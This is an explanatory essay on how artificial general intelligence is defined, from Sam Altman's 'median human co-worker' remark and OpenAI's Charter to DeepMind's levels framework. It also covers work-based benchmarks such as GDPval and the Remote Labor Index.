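# What counts as artificial general intelligence: a median human one could hire, or the ability to learn any task

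## Where do the two definitions come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at or above some human standard, but people who use the term disagree about which humans set the standard, what work or problems to compare machine and human on, and whether the machine must already be good at something or be able to become good at it. This vagueness has practical effects because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, exists to build AGI. In January 2025, rumours that it had already succeeded grew so strong that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly denied them (Fortune, 2025).

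Altman himself had offered a definition in 2022, and it combined two standards that later came to compete.

### Altman's answer

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who was then on OpenAI's board, interviewed Altman in August 2022 at a summit of the venture capital firm Greylock. The interview first came out as a podcast episode, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022), on 13 September, more than two months before ChatGPT. Greylock has also published it as *AI for the Next Era*. Much of the conversation was about business, and the definition of AGI came up after 27 minutes and took little more than a minute, going by the chapter marks in Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a machine-made summary of the video.

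Altman defined AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". He said it could do anything you would be happy to have a remote colleague do at a computer, including learning to be a doctor and "a very competent coder". According to another automatic summary of Greylock's video, he also considered the meta-skill of learning to figure things out essential. He defined superintelligence separately, as a system more intelligent than all humans combined.

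Altman's statement contains two definitions. On the median-worker definition, AGI is a system that can do what a median human hired to work remotely at a computer could do. On the learning definition, AGI is a system that can become good at any task it is set, as people can. Altman seems to have meant them as a single idea, and for people they more or less are, since an employer hires someone partly for what she can do already and partly expecting her to learn the rest. The median human is not a doctor, so if AGI could do a doctor's work, it would have to learn how.

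Software may be able to do a job without being able to learn it on its own. A developer can train a system on contracts, accounts and code before anyone hires it, and the system may then do work that it could never have picked up on the job. Altman described something similar earlier in the same interview, transcribed in Greylock's *AI for the Next Era*. He expected start-ups to take a large existing model and tune it for uses such as medicine or operating a computer. The result might be a competent medical assistant that a hospital would be glad to have, but because the start-up did the specialising, this would not show that the underlying system can learn medicine when asked to.

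The sentence about the median human spread much further than the remark about learning. New York Magazine's September 2023 profile of Altman, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), quoted it as an example of his being tone-deaf, without mentioning where he had said it. Within days other outlets were wrongly crediting the profile to The New Yorker. The mistake appears in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI's Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023), a notice of a press article, and in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire*. IBTimes UK also repeated Business Insider's claim that Altman had used the phrase on the Lex Fridman podcast in 2022. That is probably wrong too, because New York Magazine dates his conversation with Fridman to March 2023, and the longer quotation in IBTimes UK, about the remote co-worker, matches the summary of the Greylock interview almost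 word for word.

Critics mostly reacted to the words "median human". Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the comparison "a bit offensive". Miessler (2023), an earlier and friendlier reader, took the important part of Altman's definition to be that one can hire this co-worker to learn anything, from paperwork to designing a system (*OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*).

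### The term before Altman

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a passage reproduced in a table of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, which could pick up general knowledge, reason with it and take over from people in almost any industrial or military work that needs a mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He cared about whether such a system could replace human brains in this work, not whether it was conscious or resembled a brain inside.

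Gubrud's original description included the ability to acquire knowledge, but its main concern was replacing people. The phrase did not catch on at first. In the early 2000s, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and a few other researchers took it up again as a name for the old ambition of building a machine with general intelligence, when most of their colleagues were working on narrower problems. Their emphasis was different from Gubrud's. Goertzel's rough definition of 2014, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also quote, does not mention jobs. It says that an AGI system has a general scope and generalises well across goals and contexts.

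They wanted a contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of thing. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (December 2024) gives the examples of a program that writes a new bedtime story every night and another that beats any human at the board game Go. No single system could do both when the paper appeared. But the contrast with narrow AI is not enough to define general AI, because somebody could combine these two programs and few people would call the result general. A definition must either specify how many abilities are enough or depend on how the system acquires them.

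The computer scientist Nils Nilsson drew on both definitions in 2005. He held that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay, which is a standard of performance. But he argued that researchers should get there by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn and be taught any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than a special-purpose program for each job. Altman said something very similar seventeen years later, but Nilsson kept the two ideas distinct, treating automated work as the sign of success and educability as his proposed way to achieve it.

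The kind of work expected of AGI also changed. Gubrud's factory and airplane have a physical side, and in 2010 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine has to walk into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. Robots stayed bad at such tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes how common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world, with AGI coming to mean first mastery of cognitive tasks and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Altman's remote co-worker belongs to this last stage. The change could be seen as a sensible focus on what matters economically or as redefining the goal to fit what AI was already achieving. Either way, a system that meets the 2022 standard might fail Gubrud's.

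OpenAI's wording has also changed. Its 2018 Charter sets the bar at outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. OODA Loop's *3 Ways Tomorrow's AI Will Differ From Today's Chatbots* (2023) reports that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, set a different bar in October 2023, describing a system that can generalise across many domains and would be "equivalent to human work". By early 2025 Altman was calling AGI "a very sloppy term", in a Bloomberg interview quoted by TIME.

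### Four choices

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and early critic of his own field, wrote in 1976 that the concept of intelligence is meaningless without a frame of reference, some domain of thought and action in which to judge it. He took this as a reason to drop the question of whether machines might surpass people in general intelligence. A less drastic response is to supply the frame. For AGI, that means choosing which people are the standard, which tasks count, under what conditions the system has to do them, and whether to measure performance or learning. People who define AGI often state only one or two of these choices.

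The reference group is the set of people whose performance an AI must match to count as AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses two groups to define two kinds of AGI. "Weak" AGI works at the level of the average human, while "full" AGI matches or exceeds experts at roughly all intellectual tasks. These levels are far apart, and Altman's own phrasing draws on both. Miessler noticed this early. He read "median human" as a person with the median IQ, which is 100 by construction, and objected that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs something more like 120. That figure is a guess, but his objection holds without it because the median human is usually not a competent professional.

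Generality can also be defined without a reference group. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed that an agent is fully general if it covers all tasks up to the same level of difficulty, where difficulty is determined by the resources a task needs. They measure the height of that level separately, so a system could be fully general and still rather weak. A comparison with human workers cannot represent that combination.

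Definitions of AGI differ in which tasks they cover, from paid work at a computer, through all paid work including the physical kind, to everything a person can do. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further, starting from the idea that a general intelligence should be able to learn whatever any other agent could learn. Humans cannot learn some things, so the paper concludes that they are not general intelligences. In support, it cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who holds that even human intelligence is very specialised. This seems right as a point about the word "general", but as a definition of AGI it would set a standard no person has ever met, which is hardly what investors or governments mean by the term. The words "as people can" in the learning definition keep the range within human reach.

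An AI that takes a test or does a job has several parts. A model is the trained core, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the program turns inputs into useful outputs. On its own, a language model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time of the Greylock interview, takes in text and produces text. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human intervention. It is typically a model inside a harness that lets it operate a computer. TIME wrote of agents that might keep acting for days at a time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other and with people.

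Each of these leaves testers room to change the result. A model may fail a task with a bare harness and pass it with a better one, and a tester has to decide which attempt counts. The time and help allowed also matter. *Keep the Future Human* requires full AGI to work without needing help or oversight, whereas a median new employee gets a good deal of both. Price matters too. A comment under the forum post *2022 was the year AGI arrived* quotes a standard that requires an AI to beat a remote human at every task while running on hardware that costs $10 an hour. Without the price limit, a system that could do a clerk's work for a million dollars a day would qualify, though no one would hire it. Altman's definition uses the word "hire", so it presumably includes cost, though he gave no number.

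Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight notions of generality that machine learning researchers use, often without saying which one they mean. One of their distinctions, between being trainable for any task and performing many predefined tasks, roughly matches the difference between the learning definition and the median-worker definition.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a clear case for requiring the ability to learn. It defines a skill as the ability to achieve a specific goal under specific known conditions, and intelligence as a "meta-skill", a word Altman also uses, that creates other skills. It argues that everyday human tasks often involve unfamiliar conditions, and that a system's builders cannot foresee all of these and equip it with a skill for each. To handle such tasks, the system must therefore be able to create new skills as it goes. François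 Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, had already based a measure of intelligence on a similar idea in 2019, emphasizing how efficiently a system acquires skills.

The argument has merit, but it depends on how often real work involves conditions that training did not cover. If a remote job is mostly routine, a system with enough existing skills could do nearly all of it and rarely need to learn a new one. How often unfamiliar conditions arise is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a payroll clerk's job and a research chemist's.

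"Learning" is also ambiguous. In-context learning is learning from material in the current input, without any change to the model's weights. A model given a company's style guide along with a draft can follow rules that weren't in its training data, but it loses them in a new session without the guide. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after deployment, as an employee does over her first year. According to Video Highlight, Altman spoke in the Greylock interview of models that learn continuously as something still to come. Press definitions tend to omit these distinctions. Fortune, for example, describes AGI as capable of "understanding, learning, and performing" any intellectual task that a human can do, without mentioning that a system might perform tasks but not learn, or learn only until the session ends.

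## Who is the median human, and what work counts?

The median in Altman's phrase "median human that you could hire as a co-worker" depends on the group being measured, which could be all adults, the people who apply for a given job, the people who already do it, or ordinary adults who have been trained for it.

Whether an AI system outperforms the median human depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a firm sets a bookkeeping exam with 100 marks, in which candidates record a month of transactions, reconcile them with a bank statement and find some planted errors. An AI system scores 70. It beats 98% of a random sample of adults who take the same exam, mainly because most adults have never reconciled an account. It also beats 60% of the people who answer the firm's job advertisement, but only 20% of working bookkeepers.

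A system can be at the 98th percentile of all adults but only the 20th percentile of bookkeepers. If one adult in a hundred is a bookkeeper, the 80% of bookkeepers who outscore the system make up only 0.8% of all adults. The other 1.2% who outscore it might be accountants or retired bookkeepers. Even a system that scored below every practising bookkeeper could be at the 99th percentile of adults. So an employer learns very little from a developer's report that its model beats most people at some professional task.

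The comparison also depends on how much training the median human gets. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but many would expect an AGI to play a passable game, so a commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an online essay, proposed comparing AI with the median human after one month of training. The month is arbitrary. In the invented exam, it might bring the median adult to 60 marks, so the system would pass with 70, while a year might bring her to 75, so it would fail. A reply suggested "appropriate training" instead and allowed the AI the same training, since no system could know an organisation's classified procedures in advance. For bookkeeping, that presumably means whatever training bookkeepers get, which brings the standard close to the median practitioner again. Practitioners would still have an edge, because they chose the work and their employers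 kept them. If the AI has to benefit from training as a person would, the test also partly measures learning.

Altman didn't say which group he meant, though the word "hire" makes it unlikely that he meant all adults. As the writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers hire people who specialise in a job, so beating randomly selected humans "isn't very interesting". Miessler likewise took Altman to mean a solid performer, well short of a Mozart. Taken literally, hiring means choosing among applicants, but applicants are a poor standard because the wage and the job market affect who applies. If a recession left experienced bookkeepers looking for work, the same system could fall from the 60th percentile of applicants to the 30th. The median practitioner is a steadier standard and probably closest to what people mean by being able to do a job.

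Comparing AI with adults in general can still make sense if the aim is to measure broad mental ability rather than fitness for a particular job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. People and AI systems would take the same tests under the same conditions, covering ten cognitive faculties that include perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A score below the median in even one faculty would indicate a significant weakness, while a system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

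That second standard is higher than it looks, since few people are above the median in every faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well under half. A system that passed would therefore have a better all-round profile than the median person, but passing wouldn't show that it could keep a firm's books. Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will do, and that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to practical performance.

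The median adult also changes over time. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn programming or calculus, which people a few hundred years ago could not do. Humanity has accumulated knowledge, and people now spend less of their learning on growing food and more on computation, so he doesn't conclude that children have become more intelligent. A definition that refers to the median adult therefore needs to specify a date as well as a population.

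### Which work, and at what price?

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition predates Altman's remark by more than four years and is in some ways stricter than his. The systems must outperform humans, not just equal one as Altman's co-worker would. They must also be highly autonomous, while a co-worker may have a manager who checks her work. And the Charter does not limit the work to what someone can do remotely at a computer.

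The Charter is looser in other ways. Altman's AGI could do anything you would be happy to have a remote colleague do, but the Charter requires only that AGI do most work. It also doesn't mention learning. Because it refers to "systems" in the plural, a large collection of specialised programs might qualify, with one for bookkeeping and another for contracts, even if none of them could learn another's job. OpenAI may not have intended this, but the wording doesn't exclude it.

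In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) say the Charter's wording might imply physical work done by robots, but they doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since a decision made in 2021 reveals little about what the Charter's drafters meant in 2018, and a company can postpone part of a goal without giving it up.

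The answer may depend on how one measures "most". Suppose, with invented numbers, that computer-based jobs make up a third of all jobs but 55% of all wages. A system that outperformed people in all of these jobs but could do no physical work would outperform humans at most work measured by wages, but not by number of jobs. The Charter doesn't specify a measure. Todd reads the Charter as requiring that, for almost any job, you would prefer to hire an AI over a human. That standard is clear but much higher than the text supports, since "most" ordinarily means more than half.

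The Charter also leaves open which humans the systems must outperform. The system in the bookkeeping example outperforms nearly all adults but does worse than most bookkeepers. Morris and colleagues place the Charter's threshold at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults, without explaining why it should be so high. However, a firm could profitably replace most of its staff with systems that merely outperform the staff it has.

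Economic value is a debatable measure of which work counts. Morris and colleagues object that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as those involving artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price, though they admit that markets may reward these abilities indirectly, through books or successful chief executives. Some jobs are valued partly because a human does them, and Todd sets these aside when he asks whether AI could do most economically important tasks. This seems reasonable, since greater ability would not make a machine a human priest or a human chess opponent.

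One of Todd's preferred milestones is AI that can do most economically important remote tasks at the same cost as a skilled human or less. A price limit is often an extra hurdle, but a low price can also help a weak system. Suppose the bookkeeper in the example costs $4,000 a month and the AI costs $200. The firm might well choose the AI, although it is only at the 20th percentile of practising bookkeepers, and pay an accountant for a few hours to correct its mistakes. The AI fails the Charter's test in this job if "outperform" refers to the quality of the work, but it may pass if the word refers to value for money.

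The length of the work matters too. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, "including complex, months-long projects". An afternoon exam cannot show whether a system would keep a company's accounts in order for a year and get them through an audit. METR's definition excludes physical work but is otherwise much more demanding than Altman's.

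OpenAI has not used the Charter's definition consistently. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work and again doesn't specify which humans. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but doesn't define the term. The wording could have consequences, because the Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with certain projects that come close to building AGI before it does.

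### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues tried to avoid a single disputed threshold by rating AI systems on both performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Together they form a grid, shown here with some of the paper's examples.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
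|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Services that pass tasks to people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
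| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

A September 2025 revision calls Level 4 "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso". It still discusses the language models of September 2023, so the empty cells don't show what newer models can do. Morris and colleagues thought the best models at that time were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics. They think Competent AGI most closely matches many earlier definitions, and that reaching it may bring rapid social change.

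The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in it. This deals with the chess problem, since people who don't know the rules no longer count, but it doesn't settle the reference group, because having a skill can mean anything from knowing the basics to earning a living by it. Fluent, literate adults make up most of the population of an English-speaking country, and a professional copywriter would consider their median a low bar. For bookkeeping, it is unclear whether the skilled group includes everyone who has taken a course. In the invented example, the system is Competent if the group consists of the applicants, but only Emerging if it consists of practising bookkeepers.

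The number of tasks is also unsettled. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or set a pass mark. They expect that a system would have to pass a very high percentage of a future benchmark, though probably not all of it, which is much stricter than "most" suggests. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody could list everything a general intelligence might do. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because that only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

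Physical tasks increase a system's generality on this account, but they aren't required. Deployment isn't required either, so a system that demonstrates the necessary abilities is an AGI even if legal obstacles or safety concerns prevent its use. Morris and colleagues criticise the Charter on the grounds that economic value seems to imply deployment. A small change of wording could meet that criticism by requiring only that a system be able to do valuable work, whether or not anyone employs it. Their paper itself accepts a definition based on being capable of substituting for labour.

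The treatment of learning is more troublesome. Morris and colleagues include metacognitive tasks in the general column, such as learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. They call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use. This in effect adds the learning definition to the median-worker definition. But they leave open whether some tasks, such as the metacognitive ones, must always be part of the requirement. A system that reaches the skilled median on 95% of cognitive tasks but can't learn anything new might pass as a Competent AGI if learning is just one more group of tasks, but would fail if learning is a prerequisite. The paper's reasoning supports treating learning as a prerequisite, but its rule of rating systems by performance over most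 tasks doesn't guarantee that learning is required.

Another open question is which tools people should have in the comparison. One of Todd's readers complained that human ability depends heavily on tools, since a mathematician can do more with a pencil than without one, and far more with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI. Morris and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend on the task and on the realistic alternative. For example, one might compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids. By the same logic, the median bookkeeper should have accounting software, including any AI assistant that now comes with it. The standard would then rise whenever the assistant improved, so an AI system could get much better at bookkeeping for years without overtaking the median bookkeeper who uses AI. This is the right comparison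 for an employer, but tracking progress over time would require keeping both the tools and the people constant.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the grid a valuable starting point but say that generality comes in degrees. They argue that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general it is, and the grid has only two columns for generality. They propose a scale from G.0, for a system that can't perform a task in any domain, to G.5, for one that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at G.1, and a Waymo self-driving car is at G.2 because it handles the related tasks of driving. A system at G.3 works across several different domains. G.4 requires a majority of human cognitive domains, so the step from G.4 to G.5 is roughly the difference between "most" and "any" in the definitions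 above.

They are right that the two columns are too coarse, since a car and a Go program both fall under "narrow". But their own scale doesn't distinguish well between language models. It gives G.3 to both ChatGPT-3.5 without tools and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, even though the first could only chat and the second could operate a computer. Its upper levels also require an agent to operate "successfully" without specifying a percentile or a reference group. A more detailed measure of breadth still needs a standard for each task, so the question about the bookkeepers remains.

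### Is the human standard insulting, or too high?

In 2023, people objected to Altman's phrase partly because they found it disrespectful. Mittelstadt objected to comparing AI to "even the idea of median or average humans". IBTimes UK also quoted a post of 2 October 2023 by the artist Jon Lam, who thought "median human" sounded classist and eugenic. Lam accused technology executives of using dehumanising language so that the public would not care about the people whose livelihoods those executives meant to destroy.

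One reply is that a median is a statistic, not a measure of anyone's worth. Half of all surgeons are at or below the median surgeon, and nobody finds that insulting. Any definition of human-level AI has to compare machines with some people, and choosing only geniuses would hardly be more respectful to everyone else. Altman's definition also describes the AI as a colleague and doesn't use the word "replacing", which appears in the title of the press article that the Oxford Internet Institute listed.

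This reply works better for the median surgeon than for the median human. There is a median score on a bookkeeping exam and another on a driving test, but there is no agreed scale for ranking whole people and finding the middle one. The phrase "a median human" suggests that there is, and given the history of ranking people by intelligence, it's not surprising that some readers were reminded of eugenics. Referring to the median practitioner of each occupation removes that suggestion and makes the definition more exact. It doesn't address Lam's worry about livelihoods, and if anything it makes it clearer whose jobs are in question.

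The opposite complaint is that definitions of AGI are too demanding. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* criticizes the common definition of AGI as AI that can do anything a human can do. Because people differ so much, this definition requires the abilities of Einstein along with those of the best translator and the best programmer. The essay argues that people then treat AGI as a human-level milestone and call it distant because AI hasn't met a standard that few if any humans meet. It suggests "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one that reasons at a human level but may lack long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. A system as good as the best humans at everything would count as superintelligence.

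A commenter reversed the essay's title, arguing that a definition that includes most humans is the bad one. Humanity's most interesting achievements come from people who can do what most others can't, the commenter reasoned, and the same presumably goes for the dangers that first made people worry about AGI. The essay's author answered that the famous warnings concern superintelligence, so a modest definition of AGI doesn't weaken them. They disagree mainly about what the term is for. An average standard is too low if the term should identify the point at which AI could transform research or threaten human control, but a standard that excludes nearly everyone is absurd if the term should describe a kind of mind that people already have. Scholars whose argument Erika Johnson reported for the University of California take the second view. They hold that general intelligence doesn't require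 universality, and that errors needn't disqualify a machine when false memories and biases don't disqualify people.

The complaint also applies to definitions that look moderate. Competent AGI requires only the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but on most cognitive tasks, and no individual comes near that. A good bookkeeper is not also as good as the median translator, tax lawyer, programmer and radiographer. Todd's point about hiring is a possible reason to want such a standard anyway, since an AI that could fill only one of these posts would be a specialised tool, while one that could fill nearly all of them would be more like an expansion of the workforce. But people are general in a different sense. The bookkeeper is general because, with a few years' training, she could have become a competent translator or radiographer instead.

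## How can one test whether an AI could be hired?

A firm might test an applicant for a bookkeeping job by reviewing her past work, giving her an exam or hiring her for a trial period. AI researchers have tried similar tests, and the results vary enormously.

### Work instead of conversation

Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in his 2005 paper "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", which set the standard for human-level AI as the ability to do most of the tasks people do for pay. His lecture slides listed it alongside the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge exchanging typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Nilsson's sample jobs included meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. Cleaning requires a body, so Altman's remote co-worker could not pass the whole test.

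The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) rates the employment test as probably harder than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. That seems right, since a student needs only one degree, while Nilsson's list covers more jobs than any one person has trained for. But the employment test is more a goal than a procedure, because an examiner would still have to decide how long to watch a machine do a job and what counts as doing it well enough.

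In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject to do on it. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, getting feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng compares the set-up to remote work without a webcam.

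The judge doesn't reveal the assignment in advance. Ng sees this as an advantage over benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks, because developers tune their models to those tasks, at least indirectly. He also thinks the original Turing test rewards the wrong thing. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

Ng doesn't say how many jobs an AI must do. Going by his wording, a system that takes calls as well as a skilled operator would pass, even if it can't keep accounts. Yet he considers it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and success at one job isn't enough to show that. To test for wider ability, several judges could each draw a remote job at random. A system that could do only 70% of such jobs would pass ten trials in a row about 3% of the time, so ten passes would be fairly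 good evidence that it can do most remote work. Because the test includes a training period, it also partly measures the ability to learn.

Mustafa Suleyman, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, suggested a different work test. The AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The advantage is that nobody needs to judge the quality of the work, but the test measures entrepreneurship more than employability. Most good employees would fail it, and a mediocre system might pass by happening to pick a product that sells well.

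### Comparing finished work with an expert's

Days of supervised work are expensive, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that score finished products. The best known is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight.

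Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product an expert made in response. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*, mentions a financial analyst's overview of competitors in last-mile delivery, a nurse's assessment of skin lesion images and an estate agent's sales brochure. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

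The main scores come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. A grader who works in the occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model produced each one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders may sometimes have guessed the source, because models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

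A model wins a comparison if the grader prefers its product to the expert's, and ties if the grader considers them equally good. The headline score adds wins and ties, so a model as good as the expert would score above 50% when there are ties. If two equally good experts competed and a fifth of their comparisons were ties, each would win 40% of the time and score 60%. A model that scores 85% loses 15% of its comparisons, but those losses aren't necessarily failures, because a competent professional would also lose many comparisons with another.

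When the test launched, Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first with 47.6%. Its win is some reassurance about the grading, since OpenAI ran the test and had its own models in it. Tangermann reports just over 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, and 13.7% for GPT-4o, which was more than a year old. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for the research organisation Epoch AI. It won 60% of its comparisons with the experts, tied 14% and lost 26%, which puts it clearly above parity. In April, Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

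OpenAI has since developed an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without a total score, an employer can't tell from this gain how the model compares with professionals.

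Work that loses a comparison with a human's can still be acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost, and the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the expert disagreed with the original grader and rated GPT-5's work better. Experts often disagree about such work, and in the main test two graders reached the same verdict only 71% of the time.

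### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses work that freelancers had already done for money. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for a sample of past work. After filtering these samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each includes a brief, the input files and the product a professional made. The work took people an average of 29 hours (median 11.5), and the average price was $633. One project is a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, and another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

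Three evaluators independently compare the AI's product with the professional's and judge whether it satisfies the brief as well, such that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI meets this standard. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost everything failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The evaluators' descriptions of what went wrong are more informative than the agreement rate.

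When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, achieved an automation rate of 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. GPT-5 reached 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some products had more than one of these problems. Failures included a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client had ordered 8 minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. A client could reject these without expert training. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

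The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 16.1%. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later, so the best current system may well score higher.

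Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour per project and little suitable software. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications and raised the spending limit to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticises each product as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revises it. An employer would buy the model and its harness together, so 15.8% is still the relevant figure for her.

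### Why one model gets two such different scores

Several OpenAI models have taken both tests, though not always with the same harness or reasoning setting.

| Model | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | just over 40% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Judging by the right-hand column, a client would almost never get what he paid for, though someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that GPT-5.5 could take over most office work.

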